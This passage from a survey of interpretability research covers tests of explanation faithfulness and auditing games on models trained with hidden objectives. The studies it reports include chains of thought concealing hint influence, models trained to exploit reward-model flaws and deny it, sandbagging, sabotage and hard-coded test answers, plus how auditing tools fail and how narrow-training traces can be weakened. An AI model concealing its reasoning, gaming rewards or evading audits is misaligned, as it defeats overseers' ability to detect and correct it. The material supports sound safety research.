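For 300 descriptions with simulation scores of at least 0.8, average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron, supposedly for four-digit years, activated on "1959" but not on "2003", and also activated in a sentence about revamping a website. Among these 300 descriptions, higher simulation scores did not go with better results on the new test (the correlation was −0.1). Simulation scores therefore can't be used to identify the best of these high-scoring descriptions, but they may still help weed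 out bad ones, since the sample included no descriptions that scored below 0.8.

Huang and colleagues also checked whether the model uses the neurons as described. They gave it prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced the activation of a supposed year neuron with its value for a different year, and looked for a matching change in the answer. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their descriptions.

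The examples used to write a description affect how broad it is. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions based only on a feature's strongest activations tend to be too narrow to cover the weaker ones. Scoring them only on strong activations won't reveal this. Examples from the whole range of activations can produce descriptions that are too broad. One feature's description covered proper and common nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts, which is most nouns. It still scored 0.68 on detection, where guessing would give 0.5.

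Some features are easier to describe by what they make the model write than by the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, though no simple description covers the text that activates it. For such features, they propose intervention scoring, which measures whether a description fits the text the model writes when researchers change the feature's activation. Features from a trained sparse autoencoder scored clearly higher on this test than those from a random one. This is encouraging because Heap and colleagues found that ordinary interpretability scores often don't distinguish trained networks from random ones.

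Scores for the same feature also vary a lot with details of the test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features repeatedly while changing one detail at a time. They measured reliability as

reliability = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Reliability is 1 if each feature gets the same score every time. The paper classes reliability below 0.5 as poor. The estimate can be slightly negative because it is based on samples. The table gives the paper's results for the language model Pythia-160M.

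| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random choice of excerpts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

A feature's score may reasonably differ between computer code and encyclopedia articles, but it shouldn't depend on which excerpts are randomly chosen. For both simulation and detection, a new random draw changed the scores so much that the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. Fuzzing, which agreed best with human raters in the study by Paulo and colleagues, was unreliable even when only the wording changed.

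Average scores varied much less, so the problem is easy to overlook. The differences between SAE designs were small by comparison, so a modest lead for one design in a single run is weak evidence that it is better. A researcher who wants to rely on a particular feature should score it on several fresh samples of text.

### Whether models disclose a planted hint

The simplest test of a self-explanation is to add a possible influence to the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question twice, once with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should include it. The disclosure rate is the share of these switches where the model mentions the hint.

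Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. They found that suggested answers and other biases in a prompt influenced models' answers without appearing in their chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before answering. In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did in 39%. It also reports that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, their chains of thought mentioned this in under 2% of cases.

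Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did. The rate also varies with the kind of hint. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young cites, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

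Which text the researcher reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared models' reasoning with the answers shown to users in 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint. The model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning in more than half of the cases, only in its answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. An auditor who sees only the answers will therefore miss most of the acknowledgments.

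These percentages are inexact because they depend on what counts as disclosure. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that appealed to a user's or expert's opinion, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Keyword searches are especially crude. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) counted words such as "notice", "observe" and "note that" as acknowledgement, though a model might easily use them about the question rather than the hint.

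*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the deeper objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint may change the arguments a model writes, and those arguments may then produce the answer, in which case the reasoning is part of the cause. The paper estimates how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning, and gives examples of reasoning that changed without mentioning the hint. This is a fair criticism of treating every explanation that omits the hint as false. But someone who reads only the reasoning still wouldn't know that the answer would change without the hint, which an auditor often needs to know.

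A more practical weakness is that the test works only on models whose answers are influenced by hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this happens less and less with stronger models, which leaves fewer cases to examine. Success on hints may also not carry over to other influences on a model's answers. Hase and Potts trained models to give more faithful reasoning, which improved results by 35 percentage points on planted hints but only 2 points on more general questions.

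### Measuring how much an explanation helps

Mayne and colleagues replace planted hints with pairs of similar cases. A language model predicts whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, then has to say what the first model will answer for another patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. The predictor tries this once without the explanation and once with it. In both conditions it sees the first patient and the first model's answer. If A is the predictor's accuracy,

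NSG = (A with explanation − A without) / (1 − A without)

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of prediction errors that explanations remove. If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.78, NSG is 0.08/0.30, or about 0.27. If they lower accuracy from 0.70 to 0.64, NSG is −0.2, which means the explanations made predictions worse.

The result depends on the choice of second case. Mayne and colleagues discuss an example from earlier work, in which a model justifies its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. If the second case asks whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the test mostly measures whether the predictor knows what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. To keep the two cases in each pair similar and realistic, they took both from real datasets and allowed them to differ in at most two features.

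The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets about health, employment, income, marketing and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors. Explanations helped the predictors for every model, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. The last column of the table gives the share of highly misleading explanations, meaning all five predictors got the second case wrong after reading them.

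| Model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | NSG (%) | Highly misleading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0 | 81.1 | 34.9 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 | 7.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 | 7.8 |

Very small models were the worst at explaining themselves, but above a modest size there was no clear trend. About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading across all the models tested for this. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a vehicle kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that when the numbers were equal it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

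NSG also differed widely between tasks. It was 42.8% on diabetes and only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's explanations made predictions much worse (an NSG of −30.4%). Some errors were unavoidable because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. But a predictor that always chose Qwen 3 32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for the explanations, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

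Without an explanation, the predictors often predicted that the answer would change when it didn't. Explanations made this error less common. For Qwen3-32B, the rate fell from 39% to 20% of the cases where the answer stayed the same. Mayne and colleagues regard this reduction as a real benefit. One reason for caution is that any text that makes the original answer sound well founded might produce some of the same reduction. The two strongest predictors made the error less often even without explanations, and explanations raised their accuracy by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

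*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) used the same before-and-after comparison to test both feature attributions and self-explanations. Three small language models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. To make the attributions comparable, Hong and Roth turned them into sentences such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table shows the change in exactly correct predictions for Llama-3-8B.

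| Explanation | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Most important words | −0.3 |
| Most important sentence | +16.9 |
| Attribution rewritten in fluent prose | +1.7 |
| Explanation written after the answer | +3.2 |
| Chain of thought | +24.0 |

Fluency clearly didn't help. The large gain from chain of thought is harder to interpret, because much of it came from information that anyone could have learned from the passage. In one example, the reasoning stated that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and the predictor then correctly expected the model to decline a question about the latter. When Hong and Roth used Llama's reasoning to predict the other two models, it still raised accuracy by 18.2 points on average, about three quarters of its effect for Llama itself.

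Mayne and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen 3 models, whose explanations to users helped more than their chains of thought. The chains of thought were over five times as long, and the tasks were different. Neither result supports a general rule about which kind of text is more faithful.

A model can also explain itself by proposing an edit to the input that would change its answer. Researchers can easily check this by making the edit and running the model again. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), edits proposed by larger models changed the answer more often. Prompting the models to base their edits on a rationale made the edits more like those people would choose, but these edits changed the answer less often.

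### Explaining behaviour found in real conversations

Datasets of patients and planted hints cover a narrow range of behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected more varied cases with an automated procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits):

1. Take prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and sample 30 responses to each from the model under study.
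2. Have Claude Opus 4.6 look for unexpected behaviour and write a yes-or-no question that identifies it in a response.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt to test possible causes, sampling 30 new responses after each edit.
4. Have a judge model check how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B about a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses (87%). It made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses (3%) after the agent renamed the parameters to a and b, and in 57% with the names "upper" and "lower". A code comment explaining what the parameters really did hardly helped, with 73% of responses still wrong. The names had misled the model, although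 its step-by-step working was correct.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, not the agent's explanations, which may be incomplete. Each test item is a claim that a certain edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. They count the claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed the rate by 15 or less. A predictor reads the conversation and estimates the probability that the claim is true.

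They used this to test three tools for reading a model's activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so the predictor can select part of a conversation and ask what the activations there represent. A natural-language autoencoder is trained to write a free-form description of an activation. The third tool was an SAE with ready-made descriptions of its features. The table gives AUROC for 1,294 claims about Gemma. AUROC here is the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one.

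| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped Gemini predict better than reading the conversation did, and two made its predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and for different numbers of tool calls. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for the tools but found none.

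The predictors used the tools, but the tools misled them about as often as they helped. In one helpful case, Gemma had recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user stressed that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions contained no sign that Gemma was distinguishing models that can generate text from models that can't, so the predictor rightly lowered its estimate that the claim was true. In one misleading case, Gemma had looked up the Twitch channel "xqc", which the user never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't change which channel Gemma looked up.

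Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools describe what is present in the activations but not cause and effect. When an edit changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link for only 0.6% of claims. The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find behaviours that researchers had trained into models, but in those cases the hidden behaviour often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. In the CHIVE cases, the cause is usually already in the prompt, where the predictor can read it.

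Tools like these might still be useful for suggesting causes that nobody has thought of. The researchers took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a puzzling behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In each case, the models named the cause in their first three guesses at least 60% of the time. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a strong language model should be the baseline for this use as well.

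Karvonen and colleagues describe important limits of the experiment. Predictors could read the activations but not change them, because changing the prompt or the activations would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. This rules out activation patching and steering, which are among the better ways to test a cause. The highest achievable score is also unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without trying them. Anyone who can run the model can test an edit directly, so the benchmark serves as a proxy for harder questions, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without mentioning it. For those questions, the conversation alone may be much less informative, and the tools could add more. The result is strong evidence against relying on the three tools to explain ordinary behaviour, but weaker evidence about cases where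 the text shows no sign of the cause.

Self-explanations did no better. Karvonen and colleagues asked Qwen models to explain their unexpected behaviour and gave the explanations to five predictors of varying strength, but the explanations did not help. After training on CHIVE's explanations, the models wrote confident and specific accounts that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones. These results differ sharply from the gains that Mayne and colleagues found, probably because the tasks differ. A model that classifies patients from a short list of features can name the features that mattered, but an odd mistake in a long conversation is much harder to explain.

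CHIVE also found unfaithful reasoning that nobody had planted. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and its reasoning cited the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

### Do models know something about themselves that outsiders don't?

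If self-explanations help predictors, one possible reason is privileged self-knowledge, which is information about itself that a model can use but an outside observer can't. Mayne and colleagues tested for it by replacing each self-explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. NSG was slightly higher with self-explanations for all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, it was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. Part of the advantage could come from a model seeing its own earlier reasoning, but the Gemma models, which don't produce such reasoning, also had an advantage.

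Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage with a different test. They trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about Qwen. They then did the same with the roles reversed. The model trained on data about itself did not predict better than the other model in either case. Earlier results with planted hints also conflict. A study led by Felix Binder found no privileged access, while Li and colleagues, using the same two models as Karvonen and colleagues, found some.

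In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, the outsider sees one question and one answer, while in the other it learns from almost 24,000 examples of the target's behaviour. This difference could explain the conflicting results without assuming that the target inspects its own activations. Suppose a model gives a lot of weight to age when it diagnoses heart disease. When asked to explain a diagnosis, it will probably mention age, because it also gives weight to age when it writes the explanation. A model that gives more weight to cholesterol will mention cholesterol, so its explanation will be a worse guide to the first model. But an outsider that has studied thousands of the first model's decisions can learn that it relies on age, and the first model then has no advantage in explaining itself.

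That reading fits both results, but neither study tests it. A study could do so by showing the outside model many of the target's diagnoses before it writes its explanations. The null result could also have arisen because the trained models had only 8 billion parameters, or because they answered yes or no instead of writing explanations. Karvonen and colleagues also suggest that with such varied behaviour, both models may still have been learning the target's general habits, and that an advantage might appear only with more data. Concept injection has shown that a model's reports can depend on its activations, so some access is possible in principle, but on present evidence its practical value is small. Even in Mayne and colleagues' results, other models' explanations provided roughly 90% of the benefit.

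### Objections to testing self-explanations for faithfulness

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue in their position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026) that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations. They object that many of these tests change the input, but a language model may give different answers to the same prompt, and even removing a comma can change its answer. A model may also ignore the altered input and rely on what it learned in training. For example, some models still report a positive or negative sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses one.

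The first two objections are serious for any test that runs each prompt once, but taking more samples can address them. CHIVE uses 30 responses before and after each edit, and a separate agent repeats the edit in its own words to check that the effect persists. Mayne and colleagues ran each question only once in their main experiment, but they estimated how much randomness limits the score and used real cases instead of damaged text. The third objection is less convincing. If a model's explanation attributes its answer to certain words, but the model gives the same answer without them, that is evidence against the explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge.

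Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that self-explanations can be faithful, because a model has no access to the process that produced its answer. The experiments on privileged self-knowledge bear directly on this claim but don't settle it. Prediction tests don't depend on whether the model has such access, because an explanation that lets a reader correctly predict what the model will do next is informative whatever its source. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't address this point, since they leave simulatability out of their discussion because they consider it rooted in faithfulness and plausibility.

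Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging self-explanations by whether they are actionable, meaning that they help people make better decisions. A doctor might use a model's explanation as a list of arguments for and against a diagnosis, and weigh them without assuming that they describe how the model reached its answer. This use is sensible because the doctor can check the arguments against the patient's records. The approach works less well for someone who wants to predict how the model will treat the next patient. Herrewijnen and colleagues agree that acting on an unfaithful explanation isn't safe, so a test of actionability would still need to be paired with a test of faithfulness.

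## Auditing exercises on models with hidden behaviours

Prediction tests need someone to choose which questions to ask. A harder test is whether an explanation helps people discover something about a model that they didn't know to look for. Researchers study this with auditing games. One team trains a language model to have a hidden behaviour, such as favouring one country's interests in policy discussions, and usually to deny having it. Another team, or an AI agent, investigates the model with a given set of tools and then says what it thinks the behaviour is. A judge can check the answer because the first team planted the behaviour.

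The usual measure of a tool is its uplift:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

If auditors succeed in 10 of 20 attempts with a tool and in 6 of 20 without it, the tool's uplift is 20 percentage points. The uplift excludes anything the auditors could have learned just by talking to the model.

### Four human teams and one hidden objective

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They gave a language model a hidden objective concerning reward models, which developers train to imitate human ratings and then use to score a language model's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the language model on documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to conceal its reasons. It also exploited the other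 five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than only 47 separate behaviours.

The four teams of auditors had different access. *Methodology and findings on detecting hidden misalignment in AI models*, an anonymous set of notes on the study, lists it as follows:

| Team | Model weights and training data | Sparse autoencoders | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
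| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No | No | No |

Between them, the successful teams used SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. Team 3 succeeded without SAEs, so they were not necessary. Team 4 lacked both the weights and the data, so its failure doesn't show which of them mattered. The training data was also unusually helpful because it included documents describing the flaws. An auditor of an ordinary model is unlikely to find such documents.

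Four teams are too few to measure uplift, and people can't play the same game again once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* therefore gave the game to an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as needed. The agent found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data contributed most to its success. However, the researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so these results may be unrepresentative.

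Some of the same techniques gave different results in a replication on another model. In the original game, one unusual prompt made the model continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, and 11.4% of the continuations revealed something about the flaws. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, found a rate close to zero on their version, built from Llama 3.3 70B. They found an SAE feature that was active where the model exploited a flaw, but it also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and they were unsure whether it would have led an auditor to the objective.

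### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) addressed that kind of uncertainty with a much larger set of models. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in certain situations. For example, one model gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and another criticises AI regulation when it discusses specific laws.

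The researchers trained models to show each of the 14 behaviours, using either example conversations or documents that described the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. They made one model for each combination, 56 in total.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the audited model in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if a second language model judged that any of them matched. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model in each set-up, which made 896 runs per set-up.

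Black-box tools only query the model, while white-box tools read or change its activations. Three of the black-box tools make the model produce something other than a normal answer. Prefilling supplies the first words of its reply, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue text outside the chat format. The researchers tested an assisted version of each, in which another language model writes up to 100 varied prompts and returns all the results.

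| What the investigator had | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | 58.0 |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2 |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6 |
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| The same three tools without assistance | 34.5–35.0 |
| Conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

The investigator did best with tools that only query the model. All five white-box tools did worse overall than the three assisted tools. The worst set-up in the table was steering towards honesty, which adds a direction associated with honest answers to the model's activations. The other four white-box tools were a second kind of steering, SAEs, activation oracles, and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations directly into likely next words.

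White-box tools helped with some models. On those trained with documents and the weaker method against confession, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. Honesty steering scored 11 points below chat, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering were the strongest, while SAEs and the logit lens added little. On models trained with conversations and the weaker method, white-box tools made almost no difference. On models trained with the stronger method, they averaged between 3 and 4 points worse than chat.

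The way a behaviour was trained into a model affected success as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over all the set-ups, the success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models (documents and the weaker method) and 22.2% on the hardest (conversations and the stronger method). In the hardest group, no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse than chat. Assisted text completion, which had the highest success rate overall, succeeded in about 85% of attempts on models trained with documents, which implies only about 31% on the others.

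Black-box tools may also be less useful for some other behaviours. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), human auditors who could only query the models failed to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### When good evidence doesn't help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator. They gave a language model a tool's outputs and asked it to guess the behaviour. Separately, they asked a judge who knew the behaviour how many of the outputs were strong evidence for it. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the investigator, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

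One cause is that the investigator didn't use the tools enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the investigator never tried it. On behaviours that the assisted version reliably exposed, the investigator succeeded only about 15% of the time with the ordinary version. The assisted version helped largely because it generated varied prompts for the investigator.

Tools can also distract the investigator. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Investigators that read the Petri conversations questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. The conversations helped them identify a model that gives in to users who are wrong, which they did in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone. But they identified a model with strong views on animal welfare in only 37 runs,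 compared with 60 for chat alone.

Even relevant evidence may not suggest the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. SAEs revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. The feature's relevance is easy to see once one knows about the cheating. Researchers who judge a tool by whether its output looks relevant to a behaviour they planted will therefore overestimate how much it helps an auditor.

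In the best cases, a tool's output showed the investigator where to look. On one version of the model that criticises AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAEs. The SAE features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. The investigator succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 with each of two of the assisted black-box tools.

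### Traces left by narrow training

The main threat to these results is that the training itself may leave clues. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by fine-tuning a finished model on a narrow set of data, all of it about the same thing. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that this leaves a mark that is visible even when the model reads unrelated text. They ran a model before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 passages from the web, and calculated the average difference in its activations at each of the first five tokens:

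dⱼ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before), at token j

The researchers then translated dⱼ into words, and also added it to the model's activations while the model answered ordinary questions. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers. The top words for its dⱼ included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With dⱼ added, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by writing about cats and coffee.

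The researchers gave this information to an AI agent and tested it on 33 fine-tuned models. With five questions to each model, the agent identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent without the information did so for 39%, with 50 questions. For more specific answers, the rates were 30% with the information and 1% without it. Without asking any questions, the agent with the information identified the general subject for 82% of the models.

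Minder and colleagues explain the trace as a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can predict them better by always assigning a higher probability to text about cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along dⱼ with its value from before fine-tuning. The models became worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text.

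An auditor who reads "cake" in such a trace learns what the training data was about, but not necessarily how the model uses it. The researchers found little or no trace from ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. A tool that succeeds by finding traces may therefore fail on a model that picked up a bad tendency during broad training. Consistent with this, Karvonen and colleagues found that activation-reading tools did not improve results on behaviours that nobody had planted.

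Black-box tools can benefit from narrow training too. Assisted text completion worked best on models trained with documents, probably because continuing a plain text resembles what they were trained to do. In user sampling, the model that praises only Anthropic researchers generated users who said they worked at Anthropic, as users in its training data had, and this exposed its behaviour. The success of black-box tools in AuditBench is therefore no better a guide to how well they would find natural behaviours than the success of white-box tools is.

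Training can also leave accidental clues. Sheshadri and colleagues found that many of their models sometimes went on to write the user's reply after giving an answer. They traced this to an error in the data for the stronger method of training models not to confess, where an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments. Otherwise, auditors might have spent their time on a fault unrelated to the hidden behaviour.

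### The same behaviour with different training

One remedy is to mix unrelated text into the fine-tuning data. In experiments by Minder and colleagues, adding one unrelated document for every ten on the subject greatly weakened the trace. With equal amounts of each, their agent could no longer reliably identify even the general subject. However, some models also learned the planted facts less well, which may explain part of the effect.

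*The Model Organism Lottery* controls for this by comparing models that show a behaviour about equally often. The researchers trained small models to believe false facts about baking, to prefer Italian food, or to bring up submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods for each behaviour and adjusted the amount of training until the rates were similar. With the rates matched, mixing an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the behaviour clearly harder to identify in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in the other four.

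How the models were trained mattered more. The oracles identified the behaviour in 41.1% of attempts on models that the researchers had trained directly, but in 16.3% of attempts on a second set of models trained on answers written by the first set. Within the second set, the rate was lowest, at 5.6%, when the first model had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers suggest that behaviours in the second set are harder to identify because these models learned from a model's ordinary answers and not from unnatural training data.

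The training methods also ranked differently from one behaviour, tool or base model to the next. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, so chance in training doesn't explain the variation. These models had only about a billion parameters, and their habits were harmless. Larger models could behave differently. Still, a tool's score on models trained with a single method is weak evidence of how it would score on models trained with other methods.

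Artificial models can make interpretability tools look worse, as well as better, than they are, because damage from training can hide a behaviour that a tool would have found in a healthy model. *How to train your model organism* describes fine-tuned models that had lost some of their general abilities, including one that repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Among 19 models from the *Lottery* experiments, the logit lens tended to work better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a rank correlation of 0.76.

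The paper's own exercise used 163 models with a planted bias about a patient's race, sex or age. All three white-box tools helped on average with the racial bias, but steering made the auditor's answers about the age bias worse. Black-box auditing did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the bias (rank correlation 0.79). White-box tools add little when a model states its bias in plain text, so their uplift depends partly on how openly the model reasons.

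The researchers reduced the damage by averaging the fine-tuned model's weights with those of the original. In their example, giving the original weights a 20% share of the average left the bias about as strong as before. Larger shares restored more of the model's medical accuracy, but at 40% or more the bias fell below the level they required.

### How to read a result, and better controls

Uplift measures whether a tool helps an investigator form the right hypothesis, not whether its explanations are faithful. A tool could produce 50 descriptions, 49 of them wrong, and still succeed because the investigator follows up the remaining one by questioning the model. A tool that succeeds only on narrowly trained models may be detecting the subject of the training data. That could be enough for a company checking a model that a supplier has fine-tuned, but not for a developer worried about tendencies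 that arose in ordinary training. Success across many training methods is much better evidence, because the methods are unlikely to all leave the same clues.

When a tool doesn't improve an audit, the result is harder to interpret. The tool may have revealed nothing useful, the investigator may have misused its outputs, or chat alone may have been enough. Researchers can tell these cases apart by testing the tool's outputs separately, as in AuditBench, and by reporting how often chat alone succeeds. If the outputs contain strong evidence that the investigator ignores, a better investigator might succeed with the same tool. AuditBench used a fairly small model as its investigator, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between the evidence tools provide and investigators' use of it to narrow as agents improve.

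*Lottery* also estimated how often a tool would seem to succeed by chance. It scored the outputs for each behaviour as if looking for one of the others, for example by counting words about Italian food in the outputs for a submarine model. Many of the logit lens results were no better than this baseline. Such tests are easy to run and serve the same purpose as the random baselines used for heatmaps and SAEs.

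Most auditing games also don't test whether auditors raise false alarms. Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour and the investigator is told to find it, whereas an auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025), one team trains a harmless model and a model with a hidden harmful behaviour, which perform almost equally well on harmless data. The other team has to say which is harmful. This rewards finding a real difference between the models, though auditors can still succeed by spotting a trace of the training rather than the behaviour itself.

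*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models in a test of Anthropic's own auditing process. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. These three models had not been trained to conceal the sabotage, which made them easier to catch. The test also included very few harmless models, and a process that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still clear both of them a quarter of the time.

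## Experiments with people who use explanations

Participants in an auditing game only have to study the model, but most people who read explanations use the model's advice for another task, such as diagnosing a patient or approving a loan. Experiments with such people test whether an explanation helps them do that task.

### What the experiments measure

Researchers use five main kinds of measure:

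- how well people predict the model's output (simulatability)
- how often they notice its mistakes
- how accurate their own decisions are with its help
- how often they accept its advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong (appropriate reliance)
- how much they say they trust or like it

Accuracy alone can hide a change in reliance. Suppose a model advises people on 100 yes-or-no decisions and is right about 80 of them.

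| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 72 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 12 = 84 | 76 + 8 = 84 |

Accuracy is 84% both times, but people with explanations accept 60% of the wrong advice instead of 40%. In general, if the model is right with probability p, and people accept correct advice at rate a and wrong advice at rate b,

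accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b)

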